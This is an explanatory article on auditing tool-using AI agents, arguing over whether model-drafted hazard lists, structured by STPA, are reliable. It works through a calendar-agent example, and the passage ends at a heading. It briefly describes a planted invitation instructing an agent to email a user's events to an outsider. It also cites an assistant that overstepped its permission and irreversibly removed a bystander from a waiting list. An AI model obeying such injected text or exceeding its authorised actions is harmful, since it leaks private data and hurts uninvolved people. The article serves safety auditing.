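# Can language models be trusted to list the hazards of the AI agents they help audit?

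## What a hazard list does in the audit of a tool-using agent

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts through software tools such as email, calendars, databases or code execution. Before an organisation gives an agent access to real accounts, someone may audit it by examining its code and settings and running it under controlled conditions to look for harmful behaviour. The audit is based on a threat scope, a written list of the hazards and threats to examine. Engineers have long written these lists from experience and from published catalogues of known problems, but language models now draft some of them. Because the tests are based on the list, a kind of hazard that the model leaves out will usually go untested.

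### The agent and its audit

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. On each pass, the language model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the result of any call is added to the model's input for the next pass. Agents usually also have memory, planning routines and outside data sources, according to six cyber security agencies from five countries in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). For an auditor, the important difference from a chatbot is that an agent's actions can do harm. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money to an out-of-date account number. A filter on the agent's language would miss this error because the wording is harmless.

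Doshi and colleagues work with a simpler agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message. In their example, a user adds an "STD treatment appointment" (sexually transmitted disease) at noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move it to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then sends colleagues an email that discloses the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, the user approved the move, and each tool worked as described. The failure occurred because private information passed from one tool's output, through the model, into another tool's input. Doshi and colleagues argue that agent risks come less from individual tool calls than from such combinations.

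They invented the case to illustrate a problem, but a comparable one appeared in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that, while carrying out a user's request, reserved gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer, a bystander, from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The Directorate classed the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour.

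*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing an agent before deployment. The auditor, typically a maintainer of the agent or an in-house security engineer, can read its source code, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and built-in safeguards. The auditor also runs the agent in a test environment that preserves its normal workflow, and checks outputs, tool calls, logs and changes of state for evidence that a suspected problem really occurs. Such an audit has to start from someone's idea of what might go wrong, and *AgentLens* lists defining the scope as the first of two technical challenges because the risks of a complex agent are often unknown beforehand. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "audit" to mean reconstructing from records what a deployed agent did, which can start from a complaint about an email that somebody has already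 received.

### How an entry becomes a test

One possible entry for the calendar agent is that it puts private details into an email to people who shouldn't see them. A tester has to turn that entry into a concrete test case. Chen and colleagues write a test case as a triple (*u*, *s*, *τ*), where *u* is the user's instruction, *s* is the state of the environment and *τ* is the sequence of tool calls. A judge *J* labels the result safe or unsafe. For the calendar agent, *u* is the request to add the clinic appointment, *s* is a calendar that already holds the meeting with Bob, and *τ* might be `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email`. *J* then has to determine whether the email reveals the reason for the change.

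Suppose that the threat scope lacks this entry and covers only deleted events, wrong times and malicious instructions in invitations. The tester may never build a calendar with a sensitive appointment in it. Even if one is included by chance, *J* will check only that the meeting now stands at three o'clock and that its attendees received notice. Both are true, so the run passes. The gap in the list has removed both the scenario and the check that would have detected the failure.

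Official advice builds in this dependence, since the agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance tell developers to use relevant threat models to define their evaluation scenarios. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system for auditing conversational shopping assistants and tried it out with 71 auditors. The system illustrates the dependence, although such assistants are closer to chatbots than to agents that can change a calendar. It uses eight failure types, including privacy, hallucination and ignoring a stated budget. The auditor picks the types to target, one model proposes probes for them, and another checks the finished conversation against all eight. Any other kind of failure would be neither probed for nor flagged unless the human auditor thought of it.

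Fully automated auditors such as Petri, in which one model probes another, also start from a brief. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the brief is a seed instruction that specifies the type of audit. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), it is a description of the behaviour under study. Testers sometimes find unlisted hazards by chance, so audits depend heavily, but not entirely, on the hazard list.

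### Losses, hazards, threats and vulnerabilities

Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for the hazard-analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders" and may be an injury, property damage or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control it. They cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, though both also affect whether people die.

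It helps to define an agent's hazards to include behaviour as well as states. The calendar agent's hazard is sending an email that contains private details, and the loss is that colleagues learn of the treatment. If the email bounces, the hazard has occurred without the loss, and an auditor should still record a failure. The people due to attend the meeting with Bob also have a stake, because they want prompt word of any change. Forbidding the agent to send email would therefore prevent the disclosure but cause a different loss.

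"Threat" and "vulnerability" come from security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access, disclosure or denial of service. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody may exploit on purpose or that an event may trigger by accident. Both definitions cover accidents, but in practice people who model threats mostly ask what an adversary might do. "Threat" is more useful in that narrower sense when it is used alongside "hazard".

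One threat to the calendar agent is a stranger who sends an invitation whose description tells the agent to email the week's events to an outside address. The vulnerability is that nothing stops text from `list_events` reaching `send_email`. The same vulnerability allows the accident with the clinic appointment, but a tester working only from a list of threats would plant hostile invitations and might never try an ordinary user with an awkward appointment. Doshi and colleagues find a similar imbalance in research on controlling information flow in agents, most of which concentrates on planted instructions and neglects broader safety problems.

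### False entries, omissions and coverage

Suppose a draft list for the calendar agent warns that the agent may pay for a meeting room without permission. A reviewer can check this entry against the agent's three tools, see that none of them makes payments, and delete it in seconds. A missing hazard is harder to catch because there is no entry to check. The reviewer has to think of it unprompted, and if nobody does, the list will still look complete.

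False entries and omissions also have different consequences. A false entry wastes some reviewing time and perhaps a few tests, while an omission does no harm until the agent is in use. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering for robots and other physical systems, addresses omissions that go unnoticed until an incident after deployment reveals them. This doesn't justify padding the list, though. The *STPA Handbook* recommends grouping or combining entries once there are more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, partly because unnecessary detail makes missing items harder to spot.

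The natural measure of omission is coverage, also called recall: the share of a reference set of hazards that a list contains. With *L* for the list and *R* for the reference set,

coverage = |*L* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

If the reference set holds eight hazards and the list has six of them, coverage is 75 per cent. Siddique defines the quality of a safety analysis by the same kind of fraction, but with the complete set of safety-critical issues as the denominator. Nobody has that set, and Siddique accepts that no one can verify before deployment whether an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm. Anyone who wants a number has to use a substitute, such as a list by experts, a record of past incidents or a published catalogue, and the score can't account for hazards missing from that substitute.

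The effect can be large. Suppose the experts who wrote the eight reference hazards missed four others, including revealing appointment titles, and the list under test misses the same four. The list then covers half of all twelve hazards, though it scores 75 per cent against the reference set. A rival list that included appointment titles would earn no credit for it, since the reference set has no matching entry, and a strict scorer might even mark the entry as false.

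Hazards are also hard to count. "Discloses private information" can count as one hazard or as three (health details, salaries and the whereabouts of colleagues), and the choice changes the denominator of any coverage figure. A list of hazards for a tool-using agent also has no natural stopping point. Chen and colleagues regard the full space of unsafe scenarios as unbounded and do not claim that their own tests are absolutely complete. A coverage figure therefore means little unless readers know who made the reference set and how.

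### Where models write the list

Models are used at several points in this work, with varying freedom. The clearest example of a model drafting a threat model is in ordinary software. According to *Improving the threat model*, a help page for OpenAI's Codex Security, the system writes a first draft from the code in a repository, people edit it, and the result shapes later scans and the ranking of findings. OpenAI advises users to edit the draft when findings are missing the areas they care about. This helps with areas the user already has in mind, but not with those that neither the user nor the model has thought of.

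Siddique reports that safety engineering teams increasingly use language models to generate fault trees, which trace a failure to its possible causes, and to fill in failure mode and effects analysis tables, which record how each part of a system can fail and with what result. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a model drafts the losses, hazards and later parts of an STPA, and after each part it prompts the engineer to say what to add, remove or explain further.

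Researchers also use models to list hazards when they audit agents. Chen and colleagues give a model the tools in an agent's environment and have it list sequences of calls that a real user might trigger and reason about how each could go wrong. They then turn the results into executable tests. In the shopping-assistant system, Park and colleagues have a model propose three candidate probes at a time, which the auditor can use, edit or discard. Lv and colleagues restrict the model more for part of their audit, where it searches an agent's source code with ten routines based on a published top-ten list of risks for agentic applications. In that part, people have set the categories and the model looks for instances. When a model also chooses the categories, its choices can leave out a whole kind of hazard.

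One position is that a structured method such as STPA makes hazard lists reliable even when a language model writes them. STPA works from losses to hazards, then uses a model of who controls what in a system to find the actions that could cause those hazards. Siddique's analysis instead supports having people list hazards for themselves before they see the model's list. Sceptics of both positions hold that nobody can show any hazard list to be complete, whether a person or a model wrote it. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much models leave out, whether the gaps fall in particular kinds of hazard, and whether there is any independent source to score a list against. People also disagree about whether reviewers notice what is missing or show automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, and about whether running the agent reveals what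 the list missed.

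## The case that a structured method makes model-written lists reliable

Someone who asks a chatbot for the hazards of a calendar agent gets a list with no visible principle behind it and cannot tell how much the list covers. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes the same problem in safety engineering generally. Free-form prompting gives results that vary in structure and are hard to review systematically or connect to the inputs. The paper proposes a constrained workflow led by an engineer instead.

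Defenders of structured methods argue that the method makes the list exhaustive, while the model supplies labour and breadth. The method sets the questions, so none gets left out because the analyst was tired or already sure of the answer. The model then answers them all in minutes, drawing on more fields than any one engineer knows. If this division of work holds, it hardly matters that a model without the method would miss half the hazards, because nobody relies on it to recall them unprompted.

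STPA is a good candidate for the method. Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies it, argues that older techniques such as fault tree analysis rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete (Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*). Those techniques mostly cover accidents in which something breaks. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, such as the calendar agent's disclosure of a clinic appointment.

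### STPA on the calendar agent

The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps. The analyst first lists losses and hazards, then draws a control structure, which is a diagram of the controllers in a system, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for unsafe uses of each action and, finally, works out what could cause them.

Stakeholders decide the losses. Doshi and colleagues, who adapt STPA to agents, ask what each group values and invert the answer. Privacy becomes the disclosure of private information, and timely news becomes late word of a change. A third loss, that the user misses something important, covers the deleted and wrongly moved events that Doshi and colleagues also mention. Three hazards could bring these losses about:

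- H1: The system sends private details to someone who should not see them.
- H2: People invited to a meeting have the wrong time for it.
- H3: The calendar contains wrong, missing or clashing events.

None of these hazards names a component or a cause. The handbook warns that an entry such as "the model misreads an event title" would narrow the search too early and make other causes easy to overlook. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, for example that it must keep private details from people who should not see them.

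The control structure is drawn with higher authority higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. In the simplest version for the calendar agent, the agent is at the top, the calendar and email service are below it, and the agent's three tools are its control actions. Strictly, `list_events` is a request for feedback, but according to the handbook such mislabelling seldom affects the results, because the last step examines missing and late feedback anyway. Each controller also has a process model, which is the information it treats as true about the system it controls. The agent's process model is roughly the information about the calendar in its current input.

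The third step looks for unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types: a controller may fail to give an action, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong duration. Pairing each of three tools with each of these types gives 12 slots.

| Tool | Not called | Called | Called too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
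|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | The agent moves a meeting without first checking for clashes (H3) | The agent reads every event's full details just before writing to colleagues (H1) | The agent reads the calendar before the user's latest edit and works from old entries (H3) | Not applicable |
| `update_event` | The agent leaves the meeting at noon after the user has agreed to move it (H3) | The agent moves an important meeting to make room for a trivial one (H3) | The agent moves the meeting when people are already on their way (H2) | Not applicable |
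| `send_email` | The agent does not tell Bob that the meeting has moved (H2) | The agent sends colleagues an email that mentions the clinic appointment (H1) | The agent announces a new time before the user has agreed to it (H2) | Not applicable |

An analyst without the table would probably think of the clinic email but could more easily forget the cases in the "not called" column. People looking for harmful behaviour tend to look at what an agent does, and a call it never makes leaves no entry in the log, even when the missing call means that Bob turns up at noon to an empty room.

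The last column is empty because a single tool call has no duration. The handbook tells analysts to review every "not applicable" verdict, so suppose the agent emails only three of a meeting's five attendees. Each email is a separate action, so the two missing ones belong under "not called", though the table would also have a place for the problem if an analyst classed it as stopping too soon.

The handbook calls the four types "provably complete" because a controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Any unsafe action that someone thinks of will therefore fit one of the columns, but the types don't guarantee that someone will think of every unsafe action. A single cell can hold several entries. For an aircraft's automatic brakes, the handbook lists three under "providing": braking during a normal take-off,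 braking too weakly on landing, and braking unevenly.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. The agent might mention the clinic because it was instructed to give reasons for changes, or because `list_events` returns the title without marking it as private. Asking how an adversary could tamper with the feedback or the command adds security scenarios, such as the stranger's invitation with instructions hidden in its description. The step also covers correct actions that fail on the way, as when the agent writes to Bob and a mail server discards the message. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them.

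Finally, each unsafe control action becomes a rule for the controller. For example, "the agent does not tell Bob" becomes "the agent must tell every attendee when it moves a meeting". Doshi and colleagues reach almost the same rule without filling in the table. Theirs requires one email to each attendee directly after every `update_event`, and a second rule forbids any email that contains data private to its recipient. They then modelled the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length, and found no sequence that broke the rules with their policies in force. A structured analysis can therefore come close to guaranteeing safety, but only against the hazards that someone has listed.

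### How much work the model takes over

Twelve slots are manageable, but the numbers rise quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe control actions and, with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios. This growth is proportional, not exponential as they call it, because each additional control action adds four unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios. Even so, 320 scenarios are far more than a small team wants to write by hand.

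Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, reported hearing of engineering teams that already used ChatGPT for STPA on safety-critical systems, but could find no careful study of the practice.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the first two steps to people. GPT-4o receives the losses, the hazards and an image of the control structure, and drafts the unsafe control actions and scenarios. An engineer discards the wrong ones and adds others. In a trial on the handbook's aircraft-braking example, annotators judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 scenarios to be both correct and useful. Those figures don't measure how much the model left out.

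The trial gives some evidence for structure, because the diagram kept the model on its subject where the format required a link to the diagram. The prompt included hazards that the handbook borrows from other systems, among them a satellite and a nuclear power plant. Each unsafe control action had to name an action in the diagram, and all 50 were about the brakes. The scenarios could link to a hazard alone, and 22 of the 50 were about borrowed hazards, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. The human check didn't catch these, as the annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful.

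The same team had the model judge 75 pairings of hazards and losses from the handbook. It found every link recorded there, and several more that the researchers think the handbook should have included. For instance, the handbook's radiation therapy example does not connect needless exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a non-patient. Defenders of the position count on this thoroughness in routine checking, but the handbook is public and may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

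Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) give the best illustration of breadth in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a position paper that applies a partly automated STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard they say they would not otherwise have anticipated is that the chatbot might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

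Hong and colleagues involve people at set points in the process. Developers choose stakeholders from the model's suggestions, supervise the merging of similar hazards, decide which hazards to pursue and judge the proposed safeguards. In the example, they merged the 1,159 hazards into 50 and followed up three. Even 50 is five times the top of the range the *STPA Handbook* recommends for system-level hazards. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable. They also warn against over-reliance on the model and say that developers without safety training may produce a shallower analysis.

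### Slots that the model cannot skip

Raeisdanaei and colleagues ask the model for a chosen number of unsafe control actions, such as 50. Nothing in that arrangement ensures that every action receives all four types. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* removes the weakness with ordinary code. A model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type:

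number of slots = 4 × number of control actions

The model must fill each slot with a specific unsafe control action or justify the answer "not applicable". For each unsafe control action, the code adds a slot for a constraint. The researchers call this "completeness by construction", because the model can no longer skip a type without saying so.

Eight automatic validators then check the finished analysis. The paper's two lists of them differ slightly, but both include vague wording, overconfidence, unverified safety standards, and missing statements of confidence or limitations. One validator rejects wording that presents the analysis as complete. If any errors remain, the software withholds the PDF and email versions until an engineer fixes them or records a reason for going ahead. The validators mostly check form, and they can't establish whether an entry is true of the system. The slots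 can also mislead a reader. When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight answers that the software could not read, the software logged them and entered "not applicable", which put a technical fault under the same heading as a safety judgement.

### Turning the tool on itself

A tool that drafts safety analyses can do harm, for instance by inventing a standard or losing track of which model wrote what. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* therefore uses its tool to analyse the tool's own design. The model's prompt contained a "constitution" of 29 principles. Twenty-one concern the analysis, such as covering all four types and inventing no standards. The other eight govern the surrounding software, for example by requiring a log of every model call. The researchers derived these eight by applying STPA to AI-assisted safety tools in general.

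The researchers then counted how many principles appeared in the tool's analysis of itself. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 and all eight of the others. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. On a second tool, a code-review assistant, the strong pair recovered 17 of the 21 and all eight. They conclude that the model's capability, rather than the wording of the principles, limits the results.

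This is weaker evidence than it looks that the method finds what matters. "Recovered" means that a keyword pattern matched the text, and no practising safety engineer has scored the analyses. The prompt also contained the principles that the models were supposed to recover and, in several cases, the unsafe control action to raise, so a model could score well by following instructions. Capability clearly mattered too, since the weaker pair had the same prompt and recovered only three of the eight. The patterns for those eight almost never matched analyses of an emergency braking system, so they were not simply matching any long document.

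A more informative experiment kept the weaker pair and changed only the constitution. The pair produced six of the eight software principles with no constitution, three with the full one, and two or three with versions in between. Over three repeats, it averaged 4.7 principles without a constitution and 3.0 with the full one. The researchers attribute most of the variation between versions to noise. The paper also reports that in an earlier exploratory run, coverage jumped to all eight only under the strongest constitution, but the jump disappeared when the researchers fixed the random seed and removed random sampling.

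Adding the 21 written principles raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 prompts designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped types. The principles made the model more careful but did not help it find more hazards. This supports the structured-method position, because it suggests that exhaustiveness has to come from the code that creates the slots, not from instructions in a prompt.

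### Why five models gave such different totals

The code can only create slots for the control actions in the diagram, and a model draws the diagram. The researchers ran models from five vendors on the same three systems: an emergency brake, a drug infusion pump and an automatic landing system for a drone. The number of unsafe control actions ranged from 45 to 183 per system. The paper treats this as a difference in thoroughness, but its tables can be used to work out exactly how many control actions each model put in its diagram. Every count from a single run is a multiple of four, as it must be if each action gets four slots, so dividing the count by four gives the number of actions.

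| Model | Unsafe control actions per system | Implied control actions per system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 |

GPT-4o's analysis with 11 control actions and Claude Sonnet 4's with 46 are equally complete by the tool's own standard. The longer one is not necessarily better, since some of its extra actions may be subdivisions of the same action, such as light and hard braking, and nobody compared either list with an expert's. Still, the lists already differed fourfold before the code created its first slot. Running the same model again would seldom reveal this difference, because in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation across three runs was no more than 12 per cent of the average. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may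 agree more closely.

The losses also varied. For the emergency brake, the paper prints lists from four of the models, with seven to 13 losses each. Llama's list was the shortest, but it was the only one that included the loss of data through a malfunction or cyber attack. Every unsafe control action has to trace back to a hazard and a loss, so in the other three analyses none could be traced to a loss of data.

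Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots when it analysed the tool, marking none as not applicable. A quarter of the slots (39) concern duration, which the handbook reserves for continuous actions. Many of the tool's actions are momentary, such as overriding a check or sending a report, so some of those 39 entries were probably forced.

The opposite fault, omitting hazards, is more serious for an audit. The code makes exactly one slot per type, although the handbook allows any number of entries in a cell. For the calendar agent, "`send_email` called" could mean that the message mentions the clinic, goes to the wrong Bob, announces a time the user rejected, or forwards the week's events to a stranger. If a model writes only about the wrong Bob, the slot is filled, and the analysis can still pass every check even though it omits the clinic appointment.

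### A controller missing from the diagram

The calendar agent's 12 slots came from a diagram with a single controller, the agent. In Doshi and colleagues' design, the user also confirms whether private information should go into an email. Approving an email is a control action, so it adds four slots, for a total of 16.

All four columns have entries for the user's approval. If the user never responds to the request, Bob doesn't hear that the meeting has moved. A user worn down by constant confirmations may approve the message about the clinic without reading it, and Doshi and colleagues note that too many notifications have this effect. The user may also approve the message after noon, when Bob is already waiting. The duration column, which was empty for the agent, gets an entry if the software offers an "always allow" button, because permission given for one harmless notice then extends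 to the next email, whatever it contains.

If the model leaves the user out of the diagram, the code never creates these four slots, or the 16 scenarios that could follow from them by Raeisdanaei and colleagues' count. The other 12 slots are full, and every unsafe control action has its hazard and its constraint. The analysis covers every case its own diagram implies, so there is no blank cell to show that the user is missing. A careful analyst might still arrive at the weary user in the fourth step by asking why the agent sent the email, but would have to think of the user unprompted, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

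*Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives a small example of this. In one experiment, the researchers shortened the tool's description of itself to 66 words, and the short version omitted the component that compares different models' answers. The resulting analysis did not include the principle about comparing answers.

### Whether a person can check the diagram

Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the control structure is short enough for a person to check. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' example, a reviewer would check 20 control actions instead of 400 unsafe control actions and scenarios. The calendar agent's diagram would fit on an index card. People can also draw the diagram themselves, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues propose, or correct it before the model continues. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* has an interactive mode in which an engineer can revise the output of every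 step.

The reviewer can also work from set checks instead of relying on inspiration. The *STPA Handbook* suggests checking that every controlled process has a controller, that responsibilities neither conflict nor leave gaps, and that each responsibility has the control actions and feedback it needs. These checks would catch the missing approver. One of Doshi and colleagues' requirements keeps private information out of emails unless the user explicitly authorises it. The user is therefore responsible for giving that authorisation, but a reviewer who looks for the matching control action will find none.

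Later steps can also expose mistakes in earlier ones. If an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards, the handbook advises considering whether to add a hazard. But the automated pipeline in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* runs the steps once and in order, so an unattended run never returns to the hazard list.

The reply largely succeeds for a small agent with well-written requirements, but it is less convincing when the requirements have the same gap as the diagram. For example, an assistant may have delegated access to the calendar, or a second agent may edit the same events. If no requirement mentions them, comparing responsibilities with control actions will not reveal them, and the reviewer has to know about them from another source. The diagram is also short partly because it is abstract. The handbook recommends grouping, such as treating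 two or three pilots as one "flight crew". A box marked "user" could likewise stand for both the calendar's owner and a secretary who approves emails on the owner's behalf without knowing which appointments are private.

One way to strengthen the early steps is to start from a reference model. In *T&E of AI Enabled System Case Study*, a presentation on test and evaluation, Charnetzki (2025) says that producing a sufficiently complete set of hazards from a blank page is very difficult, even for AI and subject experts. Charnetzki's solution was a reusable reference model for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Testers combine it with diagrams of the particular system under test. A similar model for tool-using agents could include, from the start, a person who approves actions. The list would then depend on who wrote the reference model and on how closely the agent under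 audit resembles the ones they had in mind.

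## The case that people should list hazards before they see the model's list

Siddique's *The Competence Shadow*, from March 2026, argues that reading a model's plausible but incomplete list narrows what a reviewer goes on to consider. For example, a reviewer who knows that an assistant shares the user's calendar can add the assistant to a model-drawn diagram, but is less likely to think of doing so after reading the model's draft. On this account, person and model together can find fewer hazards than the person would have found alone. The remedy is for people to write their own list before they see the model's.

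### How a draft could narrow a review

Suppose a model drafts a threat scope for the calendar agent that covers deleted events, wrong times, double bookings and hostile invitations. Every entry is correct, but none covers private details in emails. Siddique proposes four mechanisms that would hinder an engineer reviewing this draft.

Because the model's draft is about scheduling errors and attacks, the engineer looks for more of those. Checking the existing entries also takes most of the engineer's effort, which leaves little for an independent search. The engineer may still think of the clinic appointment but drop it, assuming the model would have listed anything important. Finally, a draft that took minutes gives managers a reason to shorten the schedule, for instance from 40 hours to 24. Siddique warns that such cuts can be repeated, because the finished list doesn't show the hazards that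 were missed as a result.

A ready-made list may have influenced how people searched for failures in a small study in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). Six practitioners each spent half an hour looking for failures in a commercial AI system with a language model's help. Three tested a sentiment classifier for bias, starting with 13 ready-made topics such as age and body type. They picked from these topics and skipped open exploration. The other three tested a question-answering system without set topics and began from their own experience. One wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. The two tasks differed, so the topics may not explain the whole contrast. The 13 topics came from earlier research by people rather than from a model, which suggests that any ready-made list could have this effect, including a published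 catalogue of agent risks.

### The arithmetic of reviewing a model's list

Siddique turns the four mechanisms into a formula. Let *h* be the share of all hazards that a person would find alone and *m* the share that the model finds. The reviewer keeps every correct entry in the model's list and looks for the remaining hazards at a reduced rate. For one reviewer,

share found = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* × *t* × *h*

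where *t* is a time factor and *a* is an anchoring factor that combines the other three mechanisms. Siddique supposes that framing leaves 80 per cent of possible failures in view, that 30 per cent of the effort goes into independent search, and that the reviewer holds on to 70 per cent of the findings that the model lacks. Multiplying these gives *a* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Losing 40 per cent of the time makes *t* 0.6. If the person alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards and the model finds 65 per cent, the result is

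0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The reviewer finds less than a tenth of what the model missed, and the total is 17 percentage points lower than the reviewer would have reached alone. Without the four mechanisms, the same reviewer would have brought the total to 95 per cent. Attention has the largest effect because its factor, 0.3, is the smallest.

The result can never fall below *m*, so a good enough model stops doing harm. Setting the result equal to *h* and solving for *m* gives the threshold:

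*m* = *h* × (1 − *a* × *t*) / (1 − *a* × *t* × *h*)

Siddique gives the threshold as 0.74, but this looks like a slip, since the formula gives 0.84 with the numbers above. If the model found 74 per cent of the hazards, review would raise the total to only 76 per cent, well short of the 85 per cent the person would find alone. The corrected figure makes the warning stronger. A reviewer this hampered adds so little that the model must find nearly as many hazards as the person would for reviewing its list to do no harm.

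### Three other ways to divide the work

Siddique calls the review of a model's draft the unexamined default in research on AI-assisted safety engineering, and compares it with three other arrangements.

In independent analysis, people and the model write separate lists, which somebody then merges. Nobody can anchor on a list they have not seen, but people and models may still share blind spots. Siddique's figures put these shared gaps at 12 per cent of all hazards (0.3 × 0.4), which stay missing however many people take part. With *n* people,

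share found = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − *h*)ⁿ × (1 − *m*)

For three people, this comes to 0.88.

The team can also confine the model to clerical work, such as formatting and applying the wording of standards, while people find all the hazards. The risk is that a task that looks clerical may affect which hazards get tested. A model asked to tidy the calendar agent's list might merge "reveals health details" into "sends incorrect emails", which would remove the privacy test. Siddique assumes a 3 per cent rate of such errors in work that touches half of the issues, which gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.84. In return, the team saves 30 per cent of the time on the clerical tasks. With an error rate of 15 per cent, the result falls to 0.79.

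In the last arrangement, the person finishes a list first and the model then challenges it. The person keeps the full 85 per cent, and the model can add some of the missing 15. Siddique reduces the model's contribution twice: by 30 per cent because the person's list may constrain the model's search, and by another 30 per cent because the person rejects some correct suggestions. The total is

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

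which is the best result of the four.

### How much the comparison proves

Siddique describes the parameters as illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, but argues that the conclusions hold for a wide range of values. The headline figures also compare one reviewer with three independent analysts. The table adjusts for this difference where the formulas allow it.

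| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews the model's list | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Separate lists, then merged | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Model does clerical work only | 0.84 | 0.84 | No formula |
| Person first, model second | 0.90 | 0.90 | No formula |

Reviewing the model's list still scores about 15 points lower than making separate lists. But one person who merges their own list with the model's now scores 0.84, just below the 0.85 of a person working without the model. Simply merging two lists can't lower the score, because adding the second removes nothing from the first. The formula produces this result because it subtracts the shared blind spots on top of the 15 per cent of hazards that the person already misses. Even if the model found nothing, the formula would give a score of about 0.78 instead of 0.85.

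The formula for the person-first arrangement makes no such deduction. If the person writes first and the model doesn't see that list, the model's search is unconstrained and the formula gives 0.92. Merging two separate lists is almost the same procedure, yet it scored 0.84. An audit team can therefore learn very little from the order of the top arrangements.

Both formulas also omit time pressure. Siddique accepts that it affects independent analysis and suggests a mild factor of 0.85. Applying that factor to the person's share gives 0.81 for one person in either arrangement, which is worse than the figure for an unhurried person working alone but much better than 0.68.

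The case against reviewing a model's draft is more robust than the ranking of the alternatives. If a model finds 65 per cent of the hazards and a person working alone finds 85 per cent, a reviewer has to find 57 per cent of what the model missed to match that person. Siddique's parameters imply that reviewers find about 9 per cent, which may be too pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. At those rates, the model and reviewer together would find 74 to 77 per cent of the hazards, still fewer than the person working alone. This conclusion depends on the 65 and 85 per cent figures being right.

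This result reverses with a more capable model. If the model finds 95 per cent of the hazards, a reviewed draft scores 0.95, while the person-first arrangement scores 0.92. The scores are equal when the model finds about 91 per cent. The reviewed draft does better partly because the calculation assumes that reviewers keep every correct entry in a model's draft, but that people who wrote their own list first reject 30 per cent of the model's correct additions. The dispute therefore depends on quantities that researchers can measure, starting with how many hazards experts find missing from models' lists.

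### Experiments on who goes first

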